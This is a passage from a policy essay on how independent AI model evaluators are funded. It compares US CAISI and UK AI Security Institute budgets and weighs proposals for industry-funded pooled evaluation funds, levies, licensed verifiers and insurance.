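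The shutdown's effect on CAISI's own tests is less clear. The shutdown can't be why NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in fiscal year 2025, which ended the day before the shutdown began. The unused money may have helped NIST keep working during the shutdown. NIST seems to have carried over $14.0 million, which would cover about three months of its AI work at the 2026 rate, but its budget tables don't show whether it used the money this way.

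NIST cut the positions in its main research account by 8%, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. Fewer people than that probably left that year, since NIST had only 2,218 full-time-equivalent staff in those positions in 2025 and may have eliminated many that were already vacant. AI positions rose from 81 to 93 over the same period, so NIST was protecting AI work while it shrank elsewhere, at least as measured by positions.

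The institute also lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2025. NIST had no Senate-confirmed director from early 2025 until the Senate confirmed Arvind Raman on 18 May 2026. Acting officials can sign grants and defend a budget, but an evaluator negotiating a multi-year award may reasonably doubt whether their successors will have the same priorities, even when the money is secure.

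### Whether money followed the new name

When the commerce secretary announced CAISI's new name in June 2025, he also changed its priorities. CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulations that the administration considered burdensome.

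Congress capped the institute's funding at $10 million both before this change, in 2024, and after it, in 2026. Inflation made the 2026 amount worth a little less. NIST's total AI funding rose from $51.0 million to $56.0 million, but most of that money pays for work outside CAISI.

The big proposed increase came in April 2026, ten months after the name change, and its wording fits the new mission. For example, the $5 million for research and published evaluations is partly meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values", and CAISI would use other money to analyse Chinese models. This shows how an administration can tie a budget increase to its preferred subjects.

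The new mission may not have caused the requested increase. Models became much more capable in those ten months, and NIST justified the request partly by the "rapidly expanding demands" on CAISI. The Biden administration had also sought a large increase in NIST's AI spending for 2025, when the institute had its old name and different priorities. Congress extended the existing funding levels after that request and has not yet decided on the new one.

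### The UK AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom has spent far more on its government evaluator than the United States has. The UK institute began as a taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's budget at recent exchange rates. The comparison is imperfect, because the UK institute funds more kinds of research and NIST does some related AI work outside CAISI. But NIST received $56.0 million for all its AI work, which is still less than the UK institute received.

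In November 2023 the Conservative government also said it would maintain the institute's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. This political commitment was not written into law, so a new government could have abandoned it.

Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the institute, but in August it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers said their predecessors had not set aside money for the projects. In June 2025 Labour revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. The institute may have been safer because it already had staff and a budget, or because Labour thought its work was more useful. The supercomputer's history shows that a ministerial announcement does not guarantee funding.

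#### What a multi-year settlement settles

The UK Treasury now sets budgets for several years at a time. Its June 2025 Spending Review fixed departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and their investment budgets until March 2030. An institute funded through multi-year budgets can offer a researcher a three-year job or start a long study with more confidence than CAISI can.

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Treasury makes the settlement with the department rather than the institute. The department can move money between its programmes when priorities change, and the Treasury can reopen the settlement if the public finances deteriorate. An outside evaluator with a signed multi-year contract with the institute would have stronger protection against cuts than the institute itself.

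Parliament still votes on spending every year. A government with a majority rarely has trouble winning that vote, and Parliament gives departments part of the next year's money in advance to operate on until it approves the rest. The UK therefore has no equivalent of an American shutdown, so it is hard to credit the multi-year settlement with all of the institute's stability. A British agency with a one-year budget would also have stayed open in the circumstances that closed much of the US government in 2025.

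The institute's funding has been steadier than CAISI's prospects, but its latest settlement is still untested. The settlement's day-to-day budgets began only eight months ago, in April 2026. A recession, a change of government or a report that embarrassed ministers would test the settlement.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also renamed the British institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security". He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Spending Review followed four months later, but the Treasury was then setting budgets for every department, so the timing is weak evidence that the new name affected the institute's funding. A multi-year settlement does not prevent ministers from changing what the institute works on without closing it or cutting its budget.

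### How much reached outside evaluators

Neither government publishes a single total for what its institute pays independent evaluators. The best American evidence is NIST's breakdown of the $16.053 million increase it wants for CAISI in 2027.

| Planned use of the increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff pay and benefits | $5.1 million |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 million |
| Other services from outside government | $2.1 million |
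| Grants and similar payments | $0.8 million |
| Equipment, utilities, supplies and other costs | $5.0 million |

If every research contract and grant went to independent evaluators, they would receive $3.8 million. Adding all spending on other outside services would bring the total to $5.9 million, or 37% of the increase. The real sum would almost certainly be lower, because those categories can also include universities, technical contractors and software suppliers. Even $5.9 million is about a twelfth of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026.

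Less detail is available about the money CAISI already has. NIST reports that it committed $11.6 million to grants and $12.6 million to research contracts in 2025 across a programme that covers AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, but its table doesn't show the AI share separately. The federal government publishes individual awards in a public database, so a researcher could look up a particular evaluator but would have to read each award to decide whether it paid for testing frontier models.

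The UK institute has more visible grant programmes. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million for research on how society can withstand the risks of AI, with grants of up to £200,000 in the first round. In 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on safeguards, control and other unsolved problems. These programmes, like the Alignment Project, mostly support research rather than assessments of particular developers. The institute also buys services by contract and gives some money directly to METR. The UK government publishes many of its contracts individually, so the total is again hard to work out.

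American grants may also limit what evaluators can publish. NIST plans to follow new government-wide guidance that bars grant recipients from using federal money to publish research results unless a law specifically requires publication or a federal agency approves it in advance. The administration says this is meant to avoid paying journals for research that taxpayers have already funded. An evaluator could presumably still post a report on its own website at its own expense. But if the rule also covers the cost of preparing a public report, an agency could discourage an unwelcome one by withholding approval, without cutting the grant or changing the findings. Congress could prevent this by writing a publication requirement into the law that funds the evaluations.

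## Proposals for a pooled fund for AI evaluators

Governments have given independent evaluators little money, so several groups have proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund. In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary AI Assessment Fund. In *Key Institutional Considerations* (November 2026), Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury, Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters proposed a compulsory one.

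Most of these authors could benefit from such a fund. Kalkar and her three co-authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and each also works for a company or university that studies or tests AI. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. They know the problems of the work firsthand, but the parts of their proposals that would enlarge the market for evaluators deserve closer scrutiny. For example, Kalkar and colleagues want independent verification to cover AI tools in schools and workplaces as well as frontier models, and two of the four run a project that tests AI in everyday use.

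### A voluntary fund based on capital spending

Koivula and Tlaie take their model from TÜV, the German network of safety inspectors. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than twenty business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to do something similar before a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the new fund with advice from companies and civil society, and philanthropists could also contribute.

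The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would need good internal security and a record of red-teaming, and would use methods from an approved list. They would also have to stop assessing a developer after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the UK must. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. A voluntary fund has few sanctions, though, since expelling a company would also free it from paying.

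Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending is money for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They round this to $10–50 million a company, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large American company.

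Spending has since grown a great deal. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If the four contributed 0.05% of that, they would provide about $360 million, almost exactly the 2026 budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This is an upper bound for these companies because some of their data centres serve online shops, advertising and ordinary cloud storage. If half the spending were for general-purpose AI, they would contribute about $180 million.

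The formula also misses some of the companies that most need evaluating. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and rent is an operating cost rather than capital spending. A formula based on all spending on computing power, whether owned or rented, would include them, but the fund would then have to avoid charging a cloud company and its customer for the same chips.

### A compulsory fund with a separate administrator

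The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would need a law. Companies would have to pay in advance, and the law would set out how to collect unpaid fees, what to do with unused money and what happens if the fund becomes insolvent. Each company's fee would depend on how much evaluation work it was likely to create, based on factors such as how many model families it had, how often it changed them and how hard they were to assess. Smaller companies would pay less. The proposal doesn't include a rate or a total budget.

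A licensing body would decide which independent verification organisations (IVOs) were qualified. A fund administrator within that body, but governed separately, would collect the fees and hire the IVOs. A public body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

| | Koivula and Tlaie | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory |
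| Basis for contributions | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Expected evaluation work, on a sliding scale |
| Who runs the fund | An independent nonprofit, with advice from companies and civil society | An administrator that neither companies nor IVOs help govern |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The fund | A committee, under published rules |
| Money for repeat assessments | Not specified | A protected reserve |

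The administrator would divide the money among five accounts.

| Account | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Scheduled evaluations and monitoring |
| Protected reserve | Repeat assessments, retests and responses to incidents |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Open grants for training, reusable tests and better ways to give evaluators access |
| Public reporting | Collecting and publishing findings across many evaluations |
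| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits, appeals and performance reviews |

Separate accounts make it harder for an administrator under pressure to quietly cut the least popular work. Separating the accounts doesn't determine their size, so a law might also need to set a minimum for the reserve.

### One evaluation, from fee to published finding

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has already paid its annual fee, so it doesn't negotiate a price for this evaluation. The administrator asks IVOs licensed for biological risks to bid.

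Each bid specifies the model version, the question, the methods, the staff and the access the IVO would need. Suppose three IVOs ask for $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, and the lowest bidder has poor security. The committee rejects that bid before comparing prices, then chooses between the other two on merit and cost, or by rotation. Committee members serve fixed terms and must withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. The developer may object that the chosen IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but can't choose a replacement.

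Suppose the committee picks the $2 million bid, and the developer then refuses to hand over some of its testing records. The developer must suggest an alternative, such as letting the IVO read the records in a secure room. If they can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. The IVO can also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This prevents a developer from turning a bad result into a pass by withholding records, although withholding them can still delay the result.

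The administrator pays the IVO in stages, for example $600,000 when it has collected its data, $800,000 when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and $600,000 when it submits the final assessment. The IVO earns the same whether the model passes or fails, and gets no bonus for finding more faults. To be paid, it must have used certified evaluators and followed its approved plan, or documented and justified any changes. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings, which makes it harder for the administrator to reward or punish the IVO for them. But someone has to confirm that the IVO followed the plan, and the licensing body is the obvious choice because it receives the full report.

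The developer can then fix a fault or dispute it. If the developer fixes it, the IVO retests the model and checks that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. Any unresolved disagreement stays in the record.

The developer and the licensing body get the full report, and so does a regulator or court if corrective action is needed. Standards bodies and lawmakers see anonymized findings combined from many evaluations. The public gets a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations. This guarantees that something is published, which many current contracts don't, but outsiders would need more of the evidence to judge the result. METR already publishes more than this about some models. For its findings to serve as a public good, a fund would have to require IVOs to publish whatever evidence they safely could.

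#### The reserve for repeat assessments

If the developer disputes a technical finding, the administrator can send it to a "skilled IVO panel" of one or more evaluators who played no part in the original work. Documented signs of risk or weak evidence could also trigger a repeat evaluation. The reserve pays for this work, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto it.

The panel adapts an existing power of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, which can require an outside expert, or "skilled person", to review a company it has concerns about. According to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the FCA used this power in 31 cases that year. It set the scope every time and the companies paid, but the company appointed the expert in 26 cases and the FCA in only five. The reviews are therefore a good precedent for making a company pay for an investigation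 that a regulator defines, but a weaker one for taking the choice of reviewer away from the company.

They also show that repeat work can be expensive. The FCA completed 19 reviews that year at an average cost of £2.5 million. At that price, ten a year would cost £25 million, well over twice what CAISI may spend on all its work. Rerunning an automated test would cost far less than reviewing a bank's controls, but repeating a long assessment inside a developer might cost as much. In Gujarat, the researchers repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements. An AI fund that spent $60 million a year on core evaluations and repeated a fifth of them at full cost would need an annual reserve of $12 million.

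### Objections to pooling

#### Few payers and unstable income

There are only about five frontier developers. If they paid equal shares into a voluntary fund, each would supply 20% of its money. In the invented example used earlier, where a critical report had a 40% chance of driving a contributor away, the expected cost of candour would be $800,000, just below the $1 million cost of leniency. Candour would become the more expensive choice once the contributor supplied more than a quarter of the fund. A formula based on capital spending could easily produce a share that large, since the largest company in Koivula and Tlaie's range would pay five times as much as the smallest.

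Under a compulsory levy, funders can't threaten to leave, and there can be more of them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. The levy would finance a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator of American brokers that the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. This body's own staff would test models, but the levy could finance a fund for independent evaluators instead. The levy would cover foreign and freely downloadable models that run on American machines. It would also make the fund less dependent on any one developer, though by less than it might seem, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell a large share of the world's computing power and also develop models.

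A levy set as a percentage of companies' spending also rises and falls with that spending. The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 was 77% higher than in 2025, so a 0.05% levy would have risen from about $205 million to $360 million in one year. It could fall as quickly, even though models already in use would be no safer. Thomas would set upper and lower limits on the levy, but as percentages of spending on computing, so the minimum in dollars would also fall with spending. It is safer to set the fund's budget first and then divide it among the companies, as the PCAOB does. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar, with fees based on expected work and collected in advance. In a slump, those fees would take a larger share of companies' revenue, and companies would lobby hardest to reduce them.

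#### Antitrust law and control of the fund

Competitors that agree on what to buy and from whom risk breaking antitrust law. An evaluator that the fund never chose could claim that the companies had agreed to exclude it or to hold down its price. Koivula and Tlaie argue that an independent nonprofit with outside advisers would help reduce this risk, and cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. That precedent is now weaker because the companies' own association took over the AI Safety Fund when Meridian closed.

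Thomas thinks Congress should exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law. He suggests that, until it does, the president use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor protected agreements between companies. A compulsory fund like the one Kalkar and her co-authors want should carry less antitrust risk than a voluntary one, because the law would require the companies to pay and they would have no joint decisions to make.

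Companies that wanted easier evaluations would have an obvious reason to try to influence the administrator. *Key Institutional Considerations* would keep both companies and IVOs out of its governance. Thomas would give developers seats on the board but have independent members outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas would also require new independent members to win a majority of the industry members' votes, which would let the industry block critics if its members voted together.

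A public majority may not be enough to keep a board aligned with public priorities. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board moves away from public priorities. Thomas wants industry on the board because it would write technical rules quickly. A fund mainly chooses and pays evaluators, which requires less inside knowledge, so it would lose less by excluding developers.

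Evaluators could capture a fund as well. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same social circles and hold similar views about which risks matter. A committee drawn from that small group could keep choosing people who thought like its members, even if nobody had a financial conflict of interest. Members from fields such as aircraft testing or medical statistics would reduce this risk, though they would need help judging AI evaluations.

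#### Scarce evaluators and reluctant developers

Funding could grow much faster than the number of people able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the pay of a very good AI engineer. At that rate, $360 million would pay about 360 people for a year, roughly as many as now do this work full time outside the developers. A fund of that size in its first year would probably spend much of the money bidding up the pay of existing evaluators.

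Kalkar and her co-authors would use part of the fund for training, and would let several small organisations bid together under one lead. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for a period of service, and rules to discourage people from treating evaluation as a step towards a job at a developer. These measures take years to produce experienced staff. Until then, some tests may have only one or two qualified bidders, which would leave the committee little choice. This is a good reason to start with a small fund and expand it as the number of evaluators grows.

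Developers may also cooperate less with an evaluator they didn't choose. Much of what an outsider learns inside a company comes from employees who volunteer it. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An assigned evaluator might get every document it was entitled to and still miss information that a friendly engineer would have mentioned.

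Rules can protect part of what the evaluator needs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already says developers of the riskiest models need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). Nguyen and colleagues propose putting several years of funding and access to models in the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. A fund could also keep an evaluator with a developer long enough for the developer's staff to get to know the evaluator. None of this compels anyone to be helpful, but expecting a more favorable report also gives developers a bad reason to be friendlier to evaluators they choose.

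#### The need for a statute

Companies could set up a voluntary fund as soon as they agreed on the terms, but a compulsory fund can't begin until Congress passes a law. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on the subject, would not create a fund because it would have developers pay their evaluators directly.

One reply is to make participation voluntary at first and compulsory later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this in July 2026 for a standards body that would test new models. The industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the administration was considering its own version, an agency whose source of funding was unclear.

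The weakness of this approach is that a company might support the voluntary stage to delay the compulsory one. Developers could make their support more convincing by paying several years' contributions into a trust at the start, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Congress would still have to act before the money ran out, but evaluators would know how long their funding would last.

### Whether a compulsory levy would escape annual appropriations

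A private body could collect a compulsory levy and spend it without a yearly vote in Congress if the law clearly allowed it. Congress did this for the PCAOB by stating that the board's fees were not public money. Thomas wants the same freedom from what he calls "unstable congressional appropriations".

The design in *Key Institutional Considerations* could lose this advantage because it makes the fund administrator part of the licensing body, which could be a government agency or a separate institution. If the body were an agency, the levy would normally go to the Treasury, and the administrator couldn't spend it without an appropriation or specific legal permission. Kalkar and colleagues do say that the administrator needs explicit authority to collect, keep and spend the money. Congress could grant an agency that authority, but it would be safer for a private nonprofit to hold the fund.

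Either arrangement would still expose the fund to political pressure. The PCAOB has recently faced a delayed budget, automatic spending cuts and an attempt to abolish it. Congress couldn't avoid this by removing the government from the process. Thomas notes that under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private regulator's rules can't take effect without government approval. A court might apply the same reasoning to the rules for a levy. Congress could reduce the risk of delay by letting the previous year's budget continue whenever the supervising agency failed to act in time.

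### Reasons to wait or to license evaluators instead

Brundage and colleagues recommend more research rather than a particular payment model, because almost nobody has tested the alternatives. They are open to pooling, and say even a small levy could greatly expand the number of evaluators. The paper has many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an AI insurance company, who would gain or lose from different models. They may also have found it hard to agree on one.

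A small voluntary fund would produce evidence sooner than further study, and Congress could still choose a different model later. Waiting to set one up has some value, since a levy written into law is hard to change and a badly designed fund could affect every evaluator at once. But developers are signing contracts with evaluators now, and both sides will get used to the terms.

Others doubt that private evaluators should do this work at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private market. Government testing would remove the need to choose among evaluators, but it would depend on CAISI having enough money and staff to keep up with every release.

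The main alternative to a fund is for developers to pay government-licensed evaluators directly. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification organisations (IVOs) for two years, makes the case for this in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under its model, the government decides what counts as safe, and licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet the standard. According to a critique by the Institute for Law & AI, supporters argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition keeps their methods up to date.

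Selling evaluations directly to customers has advantages over a pooled fund. Nobody has to set or collect a levy, and an evaluator with a new method needs to persuade only one customer rather than a central committee. Several evaluators might also make different mistakes, while a single committee that favoured a bad method could spread it to the whole industry.

Many evaluators seem willing to work under some version of this system. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people and organisations signed, says that embedded evaluators should keep full editorial control. It also says that developers shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings. An ordinary fee from a developer would meet these conditions, but the evaluator would still be hoping for another contract.

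Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones, but it wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, where a lenient evaluator could do the most harm. Legal benefits can also make lenient evaluators more attractive. Connecticut's pilot scheme will let companies use an IVO's approval as evidence when someone sues them. Anthropic (2026) argues in its policy framework that following federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability, which would remove some of that incentive.

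Anthropic's position combines the two models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that each frontier developer should engage at least one qualified evaluator, and that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have funding and access. According to Fathom, Anthropic's framework includes pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Even if developers still hired their own evaluators, a regulator could add such a safeguard at little cost by setting the scope of each evaluation, as the FCA does.

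### Insurers as payers

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a developer's risk, so they would have a reason to hire strict evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditors for the same reason, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible assessments.

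Insurers aren't yet in a good position to do this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they describe. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to charge for the risk but did little to reduce it, and they never built a system for verifying customers' security.

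Catastrophic risks are harder to insure. A car insurer can rely on its customers not all crashing on the same day, but one fault in a widely used AI model could harm people around the world at once. An insurer can't lose more than it owns, and its policies usually limit what it must pay. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident could cause $100 billion of harm, the insurer has a reason to pay for tests that would prevent the first $1 billion of losses, but no direct financial reason to prevent the other $99 billion. Insurers could therefore help pay for evaluating ordinary business risks, but someone else would have to pay for much of the evaluation of catastrophic risks.

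### Combining public and pooled money

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, funded by fees from companies that opt in. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors should do the evaluations under government oversight. Participating developers would not choose their own auditors, and there would be no compulsory levy. However, a developer with something to hide could decline to join, and a president who influenced the clearinghouse could influence which auditors got the work.

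Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the costs by task. Only money from outside the industry would pay for standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, because a company that helped finance them might influence every later evaluation. The industry would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions that serve the public interest, such as RAND, would run the evaluations. The concern about influence also applies to the compulsory fund described above, whose account for shared methods would use developers' fees to help produce the tests that developers must pass. Public money would be a better source for that account.

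Gifts could also pay for a pooled fund, but they wouldn't satisfy every critic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between billionaires who invest in AI companies, the charities they fund and the evaluators those charities support. People also move between the three. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He doesn't document any findings that were altered because of these relationships. A pooled fund would weaken the link between a donor and any one evaluator, but there would still be an appearance of conflict if the same few investors supplied most of the gifts. A fund that accepted gifts would therefore need to publish every donor's other interests in AI and limit each donor's share.

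Public and pooled funding also fall short at different times, which is a practical reason to combine them. A government and an industry have shared the cost of the Health Effects Institute's research for decades, though the institute depends on both to keep paying. An AI fund could instead use each source for different work. A levy could pay for the scheduled evaluations needed each time a developer releases a model, and public grants could pay for new tests and for training evaluators. If Congress appropriated nothing one year, the fund would develop fewer new tests but could still evaluate the next model.
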